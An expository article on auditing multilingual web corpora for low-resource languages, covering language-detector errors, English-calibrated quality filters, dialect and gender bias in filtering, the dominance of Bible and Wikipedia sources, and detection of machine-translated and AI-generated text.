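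Speed matters even among ordinary detectors. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) tested three of them on 200 texts, 40 of which were Somali. An older fastText model, lid.176, processed about 179,000 documents per second but recognized only three of the 40. The slowest, langdetect, had the highest F1 score for Somali, 88, but processed only 417 documents per second. At these speeds, the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November archive would take lid.176 under four hours and langdetect two months. GlotLID was in between, with an F1 of 83, though with only 40 Somali texts the difference between 83 and 88 could easily be chance. It mislabelled 11 Somali texts as other African languages, including Wolof, Oromo and Kinyarwanda. In a real corpus, each such mistake would remove a page from the Somali data and add noise to another language's data.

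Detectors can also skew a corpus towards religious text. For many small languages, the only text available for training a detector is the Bible, and a detector trained on scripture will recognize scripture most easily. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues write that GlotLID favors religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. GlotLID's high score on Bible translations, 93, doesn't measure this bias, because GlotLID was largely trained on the same kind of text. Some of the scripture in small corpora is probably there because the detector favors it, not only because the web has little else in those languages.

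### Serbian in the Bosnian corpus

HPLT 3.0 has a gap that its language detector created. The detector, OpenLID-v2, had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it sorted that text into Bosnian or Croatian. As a result, the readers whom Oepen and colleagues recruited found that most of the Bosnian documents were in the wrong language. *OpenLID-v3*, the paper on the detector's next version, estimates that about half of the Bosnian corpus is Serbian. For that paper, a native speaker of Croatian relabelled 127 samples that readers had rejected as Bosnian or Croatian, and identified 110 as Serbian.

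The missing label also damaged the Serbian corpus, in a way that is easier to overlook. Serbs often use Latin script in private messages and in public writing outside government, so a Serbian corpus with only Cyrillic text probably leans towards official sources, even if every document in it is good Serbian.

OpenLID-v3 adds the missing label for Serbian in Latin script and another for text that is not language. The older version lacked the second label and assigned much of the text it could not classify to Ligurian, a small language of northwestern Italy. Even with the Serbian label, OpenLID-v3 recognized only half of the relabelled Serbian samples and 31 percent of Serbian Twitter users. GlotLID, which already had a label for Latin-script Serbian, recognized 4 percent of the samples and 24 percent of the users.

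The developers of HPLT 4.0 decided to trust a language label only if two detectors, OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, both assigned it. This rule produced the fewest false positives in their main tests, but it also removes a lot of good text. In the test on Twitter users from Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, the two detectors never gave the same label, so the rule would have kept nothing. In a test on languages of Italy, the rule removed 45 percent of the Venetian samples.

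Detectors are especially likely to fail to recognize informal language. The paper examines 50 statements from the Croatian parliament that the pair of detectors had assigned to none of the three languages. In 64 percent of them, the likely cause was colloquial or ungrammatical syntax, such as long run-on sentences with little punctuation. This presumably happens more often with forum posts than with speeches in parliament.

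OpenLID-v2 did have a label for Asturian, a language of northern Spain, and its developers had added training text for it, but the readers still found a lot of Spanish in the Asturian corpus. The more likely cause here is that Spanish text is far more common than Asturian text, which developers can't fix the way they can add a missing label. HPLT 3.0 has 725 million Spanish documents, so if the detector mistook one in ten thousand of them for Asturian, the Asturian corpus would gain 72,500 Spanish documents.

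### Filters designed for English

Most rules for spotting poor text were first written for English. Suppose, using invented figures, that words on English pages average 5 letters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between pages, and that a filter removes pages averaging more than 6.5. That limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so the filter removes almost nothing except junk. In a language whose pages average 7 letters per word, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same filter would remove nearly three quarters of all pages. The equivalent limit for that language would be 9.4 letters.

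Penedo and colleagues tested how best to adapt such limits for FineWeb2. They tried the English limits unchanged, several ways of adjusting them, and no filter at all. They trained 207 small models, each on 29 billion tokens in one of nine languages, and compared the models' scores on benchmarks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. The best method depended on the kind of rule. For rules about repeated words and lines, it worked best to set the limit the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English, as in the example. For another group of rules, it worked best to choose the limit that removed the same share of text as the English rule removes in English.

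Automatic adaptation can go wrong if the reference text is poor. When the team compiled lists of each language's most common words from Wikipedia, some lists included many English words because those Wikipedias contained so much English text.

There is good evidence that the adapted pipeline helps. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat models trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, and the team had not used five of those 14 when designing the pipeline. The confidence threshold set for each language also fell within the best-performing range for most of the languages tested. However, some corpora that specialists had built for a single language did better than FineWeb2, and the paper classes only two of the 14 languages, Swahili and Telugu, as low-resource. GlotLID also did slightly worse than an older detector on lower-resource languages, but the team chose it because it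 covers many more languages.

For the smallest languages, the main evidence comes from word lists used to remove text in the wrong language. The team applied these lists to any corpus in which more than a tenth of the documents contained none of the language's typical words. A manual check of three lower-resource languages found that the lists raised precision by almost 30 percent in some cases.

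Benchmark scores don't show whose writing or what kinds of text a filter has removed. A filter that removed every forum post and kept every encyclopedia article might well raise a model's score on general-knowledge benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure bias or diversity.

Newer filters make this concern more pressing because they use a language model's judgment of quality instead of counting words. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had people rate 511 English documents for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then translated the documents into 35 European languages to test which language models gave similar ratings. Small, fast classifiers trained on the best models' ratings outperformed FineWeb2's rules and kept more text, but were noticeably less accurate in Irish, Maltese and Basque. The standard of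 quality is still an English one, since people rated only documents originally written in English. It is also based on educational value, so a patient's account of living with diabetes might score lower than a textbook page about the pancreas.

### Comparing the text kept with the text removed

A before-and-after audit tests for this kind of loss. The auditor sorts the documents in the corpus into groups, before and after filtering, and calculates what share of each group survived. Documents can be grouped by dialect, genre, subject or the kinds of people they mention. If 90 percent of news reports survive but only 60 percent of forum posts, the filter is raising the ratio of news reports to forum posts in the corpus.

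The clearest example concerns African American Language, which is a variety of English rather than a low-resource language. Many African Americans speak it, and it has its own grammatical rules. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for it in 12 mostly English corpora and found it in 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents. The share was 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which the team used as a baseline because it keeps only highly educational pages. Ali and colleagues used the scoring instructions that produced FineWeb-Edu.

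One of the 12 corpora, Google's C4, exists in versions with and without a blocklist, a list of offensive words used to drop any page that contains one. The document counts that Deas and colleagues report can therefore be used to calculate survival rates.

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

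The blocklist also changed the mix of dialect features. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature in the full version but far less common after filtering.

However, the classifier was not very reliable. Three native speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 texts. They found features of it in 45 percent of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of African American Language in C4 may therefore be even smaller than reported, and the 37 percent partly reflects the removal of spam. As intended, the blocklist also removed many texts that the speakers considered inappropriate for a model to produce.

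Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. They ran each on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, and converted the scores to a common scale:

*z* = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave higher average scores to White Mainstream English. Two of the other three had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which would be unexpected if encyclopedia prose were the main cause of the bias. The documents in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, and the scores may reflect length or subject matter instead of dialect. Average scores also don't show how many documents a filter would delete at its usual cut-off.

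Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, defined groups differently. They matched the names of people in English Common Crawl pages to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. The results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that filters affect women most. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men, but a quality filter that compared pages with text popular on Reddit removed 33 percent for Western women and 45 percent for Western men. That filter raised women's share of all mentions from 21 to 25 percent, even though it removed thousands of mentions of women. An audit should therefore report both the change in each group's share and the amount of text lost.

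This method can only count people well known enough to be in the database, so it misses someone like a patient posting on a health forum. Outsiders also can't audit filters that developers keep secret. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most models came without the code needed to reproduce their filters.

### The missing audit of a low-resource language

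Nobody seems to have published the same kind of audit for a low-resource language. Ali and colleagues come closest in range, with 35 languages, but they measure the quality of the text, not who is speaking in it.

Penedo and colleagues also released an unfiltered version of FineWeb2, which provides the data for such an audit. Both versions presumably lack the pages that the language detector rejected. For Swahili, where the detector removed most of the pages, these may well be a bigger loss than the pages removed by the filters.

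Few small languages have a dialect classifier or thousands of entries in a database of famous people, so a speaker would probably have to label samples by hand. Suppose that a filter keeps half of a Swahili corpus, and that a reader finds forum posts in 4 percent of the kept sample and 12 percent of the removed one. (These figures are invented too.) If *k* is the share of documents that the filter keeps, *a* the share of forum posts in the kept text and *b* their share in the removed text, the survival rate of forum posts is

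*ka* / (*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*)

which comes to 25 percent here, compared with 52 percent for everything else. With 500 documents in each sample, that would mean 20 forum posts among the kept documents and 60 among the removed ones, a difference too large to be chance.

The reader would first have to set aside documents that are not in Swahili or are clearly junk. Otherwise, a filter that removed only mislabelled English forums would seem to discriminate against Swahili forums. The same procedure would work for viewpoint, such as checking whether a propaganda filter also removes independent reporting that quotes propaganda.

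## Counting the websites a corpus is drawn from

A provenance audit checks which websites a corpus came from. Open corpora usually store each document's web address along with its text, so an auditor can count the addresses without being able to read the language, whereas labelling samples by hand usually requires someone who can. For most languages in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents come from Bible websites and Wikipedia.

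### From addresses to shares

The auditor first shortens each address to the name of the website. The addresses of the Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba editions of Wikipedia all end in wikipedia.org, so they count as one website. For blogs, the auditor keeps the longer name, because a platform such as WordPress hosts huge numbers of unrelated blogs.

The auditor then counts the documents from each website in each language and labels the largest websites by hand. Ranking websites by their document count over the whole collection would fill the top of the list with websites in Russian, Chinese and German. Penedo and colleagues instead calculated each website's share of the documents in each language and averaged those shares over all languages. Suppose a collection has a million documents in Russian and 100 in each of nine small languages, and one Bible website supplies 80 of the 100 documents in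 each small language and none in Russian. That website accounts for less than 0.1 percent of all documents, but its average share over the ten languages is 72 percent.

Penedo and colleagues picked 43 websites from the top of their list: 39 Bible websites and four from the Wikipedia family, which includes the dictionary Wiktionary. The Bible websites include large archives of translations, regional sites for Papua New Guinea and the Torres Strait, and a WordPress blog of Bible verses for children. The list also includes the official websites of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The team then calculated the share of each language's documents that came from these 43 websites.

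### Two corpora, two results

In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, or about 70 percent, more than half the documents came from the listed Bible and Wikipedia websites. Bible websites account for most of this, and Wikipedia's share is small in most languages. Many of these corpora have fewer than 20 documents, so adding or removing a few pages could change whether more than half come from these sites. But small corpora can't explain the whole result, because even if all 642 pairs with 100 documents or fewer were mostly Bible or Wikipedia text, at least 678 of the 1,226 larger pairs would be too.

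Oepen and colleagues made a similar count for HPLT 3.0 and found much less scripture. Biblical websites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of its nearly 200 corpora, many of them in African languages.

The difference probably comes mainly from the choice of languages. HPLT 3.0 covers roughly the languages of FLORES+, the test set of professional translations, so each had already attracted some investment. FineWeb2 has well over 1,600 others. Even if all of HPLT's languages were among the 1,320, at least 1,120 of the others, about two thirds, would be too. The FineWeb2 figure also combines Bible websites and Wikipedia, which Oepen and colleagues counted separately.

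They also compared HPLT 3.0 with the previous version, HPLT 2.0, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). For HPLT 2.0, the team removed duplicates only within each crawl or collection of crawls, so the same Wikipedia article could appear several times. For HPLT 3.0, they did so across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese. The number of corpora with at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven.

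Deduplication can lower a website's share of a corpus. For example, if four crawls each find the same 100 Wikipedia articles, and 100 other pages turn up only once, Wikipedia supplies 400 of 500 documents, or 80 percent. After deduplication, it supplies 100 of 200, or 50 percent.

| Language | Kind of website | Share in HPLT 2.0 | Share in HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santali | Wikipedia | 90% | 85% |
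| Esperanto | Wikipedia | 66% | 40% |
| Occitan | Wikipedia | 62% | 25% |
| Kashmiri (Arabic script) | Wikipedia | 23% | 46% |
| Bemba | Biblical | 72% | 100% |
| Tamasheq (Latin script) | Biblical | 80% | 99% |
| Kongo | Biblical | 75% | 87% |
| Dyula | Biblical | 99% | 90% |

Deduplication did not have the same effect on scripture, whose share rose in the new version for six of the eight languages where Oepen and colleagues list it. Part of the explanation may be that removing repeated pages from one source raises the share of everything else. But the team also used many more crawls and a newer language detector, and Wikipedia's share of the Kashmiri corpus doubled, so deduplication was clearly not the only factor.

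A model trained on HPLT 2.0 would have seen the repeated Occitan articles, so the 62 percent figure describes its training text. The 25 percent figure is a better guide to how much distinct Occitan writing the crawls had found.

### Country endings

Many web addresses end in a country code, such as .ug for Uganda. Oepen and colleagues counted these codes too, partly to see which country's variety of a language dominates. In the Portuguese corpus, 46 percent of documents come from addresses with Brazil's code and 8 percent from addresses with Portugal's.

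The endings can also expose mistakes by the language detector.

| Corpus | Most common country endings |
|---|---|
| Faroese | Faroe Islands 87% |
| Luganda | Uganda 75% |
| Bosnian | Serbia 34%, Bosnia 15% |
| Tajik | Uzbekistan 46%, Tajikistan 15% |
| Rundi | Rwanda 28%, Burundi 8% |
| Lombard | Switzerland 65%, Italy 10% |

The Bosnian figures fit the human readers' finding that most of the corpus was Serbian. Rundi is the language of Burundi, so the Rwandan pages are probably in Kinyarwanda, a close relative. The Tajik figures are harder to judge. Many Tajik speakers live in Uzbekistan, but some Uzbek pages use the same alphabet as Tajik, and the detector may have confused the two languages.

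Lombard shows why an auditor should not rely on domain endings alone. The share of Swiss domains probably has little to do with Lombard, although it looks like a skew towards the Swiss varieties because people speak the language on both sides of the Swiss-Italian border. When Oepen and colleagues ran language identification on each segment of text, only 4 percent came out as Lombard and 30 percent as Italian.

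Many websites have no country ending, including Wikipedia and jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Almost two thirds of the Rundi documents have neither of the endings in the table. Some endings are also misleading. Among the Bible websites in FineWeb2, bible.is has Iceland's ending and alkitab.pw has Palau's, although "alkitab" is the Indonesian word for the Bible.

### Why so much of it is scripture

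Christian missionaries have translated the Bible into more languages than any other book. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, puts the number of languages at over 2,000 and notes that Protestant churches in particular are committed to preaching in the language people speak. Few governments or publishers have a comparable reason to produce text in a language with 50,000 speakers.

*Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English* (Vashai and Maiti, 2026) describes a translation system for Tangkhul, a language of northeastern India with 150,000 to 200,000 speakers. A missionary, William Pettigrew, first put the language into writing in 1897. Vashai and Maiti assembled a corpus of 38,336 sentence pairs, about four fifths of which are Bible verses.

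Researchers like scripture because translators take great care over it, many versions are free to use, and the verses are numbered. Mark 4:9 is the same verse in every translation, so a program can match sentences in two languages by verse number alone. The numbering helps explain why researchers so often train language detectors on the Bible, though it makes no difference to a web crawler. As the previous section explained, those detectors then favour scripture when they sort the crawl.

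In 2023, Hutchinson searched the main archive of research papers on language technology. The search for "bible" returned between 1,920 and 3,890 results (the count varied from one search to the next), and "quran" returned 291 to 547. Hutchinson then examined 88 of the papers that mentioned the Bible. Nearly half concerned at least one Indigenous language, and the most common use was machine translation. Across the archive, papers that described the Bible mostly mentioned its size, convenience and number of translations, and seldom mentioned that it is a religious text.

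Religious text is not always free to use. JW300, a dataset with about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, came from jw.org. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, trained translation models on it until 2023, when lawyers advised that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, but they declined. FineWeb2 also includes text from jw.org, so a developer who downloads a general web corpus may get text from the site without noticing.

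### What scripture leaves out

A corpus of scripture can teach a model the grammar of a language and many everyday verbs, but not the words for most of modern life, including insulin, elections and mobile phones. It may not contain much about the speakers' own lives either. Hutchinson cites Evans and Sasse (2004), who observe that parallel Bibles help translate "Cain fought with Abel" but not concepts specific to a culture.

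The style is unusual as well. Vashai and Maiti list religious and archaic vocabulary, rigid and formal sentences, a large number of proper names, and formulas that recur throughout the text. Their system turned "Today I will drink more water", in Tangkhul, into a sentence about drinking a little milk. (That may not be the fault of the Bible, since translation systems make such mistakes for many reasons.)

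Text from religious websites probably skews a corpus's viewpoint most when the language's speakers follow a different religion. Tamasheq is a language of the Tuareg, a largely Muslim people of the Sahara and the Sahel, but 99 percent of the Latin-script Tamasheq documents in HPLT 3.0 come from biblical websites. In the Wolof corpus, "Yeesu" (Jesus) is one of the most frequent words, although most Wolof speakers are Muslims. Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* that such text may not match the speakers' norms.

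In a mostly Christian community, a corpus that is 80 percent Bible may be close to what people read in their own language, but it would still be a poor match for what they need from a chatbot.

### Is it better than nothing?

The case for using scripture is that many languages would otherwise have no language technology. *SERENGETI* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language model for 517 African languages. Earlier models of its kind covered only about 31 of some 2,000. The training text combined religious writing with news, government and health documents and existing corpora. The model beat those it was compared with on 11 of 20 test datasets.

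That is good evidence for the mixture as a whole, but weaker evidence for scripture alone. Tests on tasks such as finding names or classifying news covered only about 30 languages, presumably among those with the most text besides scripture. Only the language identification test covered all 517.

Tangkhul is a more direct test, because most of the training text was biblical. Vashai and Maiti used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. An existing multilingual model scored 0.03 without any Tangkhul training, and their best system scored 39.97. But the test sentences came from the same corpus, so most of them were presumably Bible verses too, and the score is a poor guide to how well the system translates a text message. (There also seems to have been some overlap with the training text, since the test had 3,856 sentences and only 3,834 had been held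 back.)

Hutchinson's objections would apply even if the technology worked well. Many Bible translations exist to convert people, and some were part of colonial projects that suppressed local religions. Hutchinson discusses the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who argues that religions backed by foreign money, schools and clinics never competed with local ones on equal terms, and that the outcome amounted to cultural genocide. Hutchinson accepts this description in some cases but thinks it may be too strong in others, because communities often adapted the new religion to their own traditions.

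Training a model on these translations is not necessarily wrong, but Hutchinson worries that researchers may become complicit, for instance by paying a missionary organisation for text and so funding its other work. They may also cause offence. Translating the Quran is contentious among Muslims, but none of the papers in Hutchinson's survey that tested translation systems discussed the ethics of doing so.

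Some Indigenous communities, however, have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. If outsiders refused to use such text on their behalf, they would again be making a decision for these communities. Hutchinson doesn't call for a ban and explicitly leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The paper recommends that researchers talk to members of the religious communities concerned, state their own religious and cultural standpoint, and study how religious text differs from other text.

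Much of the disagreement is about what the model is for. Scripture may be good enough for a keyboard that suggests the next word, as long as users know why it often suggests words like "Israel". It is much harder to justify as the main source for a chatbot that answers questions about marriage or illness, especially if nobody has told users where the training text came from. A provenance audit at least gives developers the figures they need to inform users.

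### Documents, words and unlisted websites

Those figures are usually shares of documents, which can be very different from shares of text. A Bible website may put a whole book on one page or a single verse. If a share *d* of the documents comes from Bible websites, and these documents average *L* words while the rest average *M*, the Bible's share of the words is

*dL* / (*dL* + (1 − *d*)*M*)

Suppose 40 percent of documents are from Bible websites and the rest average 300 words. If the Bible pages average 3,000 words, they make up 87 percent of the text. If each Bible page contains a single 30-word verse, they make up 6 percent.

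A single long document can more easily make up much of the text in a small corpus. The Nuer corpus in HPLT 2.0 had 272 documents and about 393,000 tokens, which in this count are roughly words. The New Testament has about 180,000 words in English. If one document were a complete New Testament of that length, it would be 0.4 percent of the documents and nearly half of the text. Auditors can avoid the problem by counting words as well as documents, which requires no extra labelling.

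The list of websites is another weak point. A diocese that publishes in only one language might supply that language's entire corpus, but its average share over FineWeb2's 1,868 pairs would be 0.05 percent, so the list could easily omit it. All 39 religious websites on the list are Christian, so Hindu or Muslim websites count as neither Bible nor Wikipedia, and a corpus full of sermons could pass as diverse. This may matter for Sanskrit, where an automatic genre classifier labelled 34 percent of the HPLT 3.0 documents as religious blogs or sermons.

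One way to check for missing websites is to look at the most frequent phrases, as Oepen and colleagues also did. In Pedi, a South African language, the phrase for "Jehovah's Witnesses" occurs about 3,000 times. A phrase count finds religious text on any website, but somebody has to translate the phrases. The team relied on Google Translate. Another option is to label the five largest websites in each language separately, which is too much work for 1,868 pairs but easy for someone interested in only one.

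The list can also make a corpus look more biblical than it is. Most of the text in JW300 came from the magazines *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*, and Lignos and colleagues point out that jw.org has articles on many subjects. A jw.org article about diabetes would count as Bible content in FineWeb2. A religious organisation would still have written it, though, and Lignos and colleagues note that a model for Twi, a language of Ghana, often completed sentences with biblical names after training on JW300. An audit should therefore record the publisher and the subject separately.

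A web address is an even weaker guide to viewpoint. A private newspaper may reprint a ministry's press release word for word. An auditor might count a state broadcaster's pages as government text, but the broadcaster also publishes football results. On Wikipedia, a careful article by a native speaker has the same kind of address as one written by a bot.

Addresses can nevertheless make reading more efficient. Suppose half of a corpus's documents about a dam come from the ministry building it, 30 percent from one newspaper and the rest from small websites. A speaker of the language could read 50 documents from each group and note how many support the dam. If the answers are 90, 60 and 25 percent, the overall share is

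0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 25 = 68 percent

The ministry's website accounts for 45 of those 68 percentage points, and the newspaper accounts for another 18. The auditor could then check how many of the newspaper's supportive articles are reprinted press releases.

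## Detecting machine-translated and bot-written text

A web address rarely shows whether a person or a translation program wrote the page, and if the translation is good, readers may not notice either. Yet even a flawless translation can skew a corpus. An American article on diabetes, translated into perfect Swahili, would give readers advice about checking their insurance coverage and eating fewer bagels. Somebody writing for Americans chose the subject, examples and advice, so even ten thousand such pages would teach a model very little about living with diabetes in Tanzania. Bots that turn databases into encyclopedia articles cause a similar problem, because they cover whatever the database lists, whether or not any speaker of the language cares about it.

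### Sentences that exist in many languages

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for machine translation by counting the languages in which a sentence exists on the web, without judging its wording. This count, which includes the sentence's own language, is called its multi-way parallelism. A sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine output, because a human translator usually works into one language at a time, while a website owner with a translation program can produce thirty versions almost as easily as one.

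Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. ccMatrix was built with LASER, a program that represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, by pairing sentences in different languages whose numbers were close. The team merged these pairs into groups, working from the closest match to the loosest. If neither sentence of a pair was in a group yet, the pair started a new one. If only one was, the other joined its group, and if both were, nothing changed. For example, "hello" and "hola" would form a group, and the pair "hello" and "olá" would then add Portuguese to it. The team then kept only the first sentence in each language from each group, because the others mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters. That left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

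| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Average translation quality | Average length in English (characters) | "Conversation and opinion" in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Highly parallel sentences are far more common in small languages. In ccMatrix, average parallelism was 8.6 in the ten smallest languages and 4.0 in the ten largest.

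The quality scores come from CometQE, a program that predicts how a person would rate a translation. The team ran it on a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions, such as English to German. In all eight, sentences that appeared in more languages scored lower. On average, sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower than sentences in two. The difference remained when the team compared sentences of the same length.

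Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. The share of "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5 percent in groups of two to 40.1 percent in groups of eight or more. Business fell from 10.6 to 6.6 percent, and law and government from 7.2 to 4.8. The total variation distance between the two topic distributions is 0.20, mostly because of the rise in conversation and opinion.

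The linguists' categories may exaggerate the change somewhat. Many of these sentences were only five to ten words long, and a short sentence without context could easily end up under "conversation and opinion" because it fits nowhere else. But the team also read 100 of them and searched for the pages they came from. Most were from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or what to do with a new boat. The English showed no signs of translation. The team suspects that people write such articles cheaply in English and machine-translate them into many languages to earn advertising revenue. It describes this part of the investigation as limited and has no direct evidence of the motive.

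### How far the parallelism findings reach

Thompson and colleagues conclude that much of the web in lower-resource languages is machine-translated, but some of their evidence comes from much larger languages. They measured quality only in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and topics only in English. They could calculate the share of all sentences that had a translation only for the 54 largest of the 90 languages, including English (9.4 percent) and French (17.5 percent). Even then, a sentence with a translation may be the original. Their conclusion is plausible for the smallest languages, where sentences with versions in many languages are common, but it is an extrapolation.

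The tools may also have inflated the count. LASER rated machine translations an average of 2.8 percentage points closer to the source than human ones, so ccMatrix may have been more likely to collect them. Multilingual websites often link each page to its translations, which makes those pages easier for a crawler to find. But LASER misses more translations in small languages, which would lower the count for those languages.

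Human translation can also produce high parallelism. The Bible has been translated by people into so many languages that a verse from Mark would score as more likely to be machine-translated than almost anything else on the web. Religion was one of the few topics whose share grew with parallelism, from 3.4 to 5.4 percent. An auditor using parallelism to detect machine translation in a small language should probably set religious websites aside first. The method also misses a page machine-translated into only one language, because by this measure its sentences look like a human translator's work.

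The crawls behind ccMatrix ran from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots became popular. The study covers only languages that are relatively common on the web, which tend to have translation programs. A language without such a program would have had little machine-translated text.

### Yiddish in many-language websites

*MameLoshnLM* applied a similar idea to whole websites in its audit of the Yiddish text in mC4. The researchers looked for web addresses that contained the Yiddish language code and seemed to belong to one of many automatic versions of the same site. They also ran another language detector and manually checked hundreds of websites and a sample of pages.

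| Source of the page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Excluding Hebrew and unclassified pages, 41 percent of the pages were machine-translated. The researchers call this figure a minimum, and their method would miss sites that publish only in English and Yiddish or don't show the language in their web addresses. But the method doesn't need a classifier trained on Yiddish, so auditors of other small languages could use it. Identifying genuine websites is the hard part and requires someone familiar with the language.

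The mC4 crawls are also old. A corpus built today would contain chatbot text too, and measuring that requires a different kind of tool.

### Why AI detectors are hard to use in small languages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement, which covers the web as a whole. The paper analyzes 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimates that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was higher in English than in other languages, and higher on obscure websites (27.5 percent) than on the most central ones (11.6 percent).

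These figures are of little use for judging any one small language, because the team estimated detector errors only for English and for all other languages combined. One of its two detectors, Binoculars, recognized just 15.1 percent of non-English AI text in a benchmark test, so the team used it only on English pages.

An auditor can correct for such errors if their size is known. Let *s* be the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags and *f* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. If it flags a share *o* of all pages, the true share *p* of AI-written pages is

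*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

(Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, which also carries the uncertainty about *s* and *f* into the final estimate.) Suppose that *f* is 1 percent, an invented figure, and that a detector recognizes 15.1 percent of AI text, as Binoculars did. If 24 percent of the pages in a corpus are AI-written, the detector will flag only 4.4 percent of all pages. The formula recovers the 24 percent from that 4.4 percent, but only with the right value of *s*. If the detector recognized only 8 percent of AI text in Swahili, the same 4.4 percent would mean that nearly half the corpus was AI-written.

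So an auditor needs a good estimate of *s* for the language in question, which requires a test set of text whose origin is certain. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) describes one for translations, including Swahili and Afrikaans. People and machines translated the same source sentences, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing differences in topic. The evaluation data contains about seven times as many machine translations as human ones, so a detector that labelled everything as machine-made would be right almost 88 percent of the time. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on each group, on which such a detector would score 50 percent. All the Swahili and Afrikaans machine translations came from the same four systems that supplied the training examples, so a good score would not prove that the detector can recognize output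 from other systems.

The false positive rate *f* is usually easier to estimate, because auditors can run the detector on text from before chatbots existed. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff did this in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) for new articles in English, French, German and Italian. They set two detectors to flag at most 1 percent of articles from before March 2022. The detectors then flagged more than 5 percent of the English articles created in August 2024, and fewer in the other three languages. Subtracting the earlier rate gave a lower bound of 4.4 percent for English.

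In small languages, however, an auditor can't assume that people wrote the older text. If two fifths of the older Yiddish pages came from translation programs, the pages a detector flags there can't all be counted as false positives. Brooks and colleagues saw that AI detectors can flag machine translations too. One of their two detectors flagged 57 articles by a single contributor to the Italian Wikipedia, who had labeled them as translations from French. An auditor of a small language would probably need a baseline from printed books or from writers whose work is well known.

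### Wikipedia after the removal of repeated text

Wikipedia is easier to audit for automated text than the open web, because it records who created each article and every later edit. It also matters more than its size suggests, since it supplies much of the text in many small corpora.

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) treated all the non-English editions of Wikipedia like a messy web crawl. They first deleted characters in scripts that a language doesn't use, such as Latin letters in Cherokee articles. They then removed articles with identical text. Finally, they used MinHash, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb2, to remove nearly identical articles, those with a similarity above 0.85.

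| Step | Share of articles removed | Share of characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Identical articles | 1% | 0.16% |
| Nearly identical articles | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| Total | 29.36% | 11.68% |

A few editions lost most of their articles. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 percent to the second step alone, because many of its articles contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". The third step removed 80 percent of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. This step is good at finding articles written from a template because they often differ only in a name and a few numbers, as in a set of Pangasinan-language articles on Philippine regions. Editions with a larger estimated share of bot-written articles tended to lose more to this step (the correlation was 0.63). The estimate, which came from earlier work, was 99 percent for Cebuano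 and 68 percent for Swedish.

The team then used *k*-means, a method that groups similar items, to sort the editions into four quality levels based on the share of articles and the share of characters each had kept. Editions in the first level had lost the least. An edition's size was a poor guide to its quality level. The first level included 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources, while Swedish and Vietnamese fell into the third and Cebuano into the fourth.

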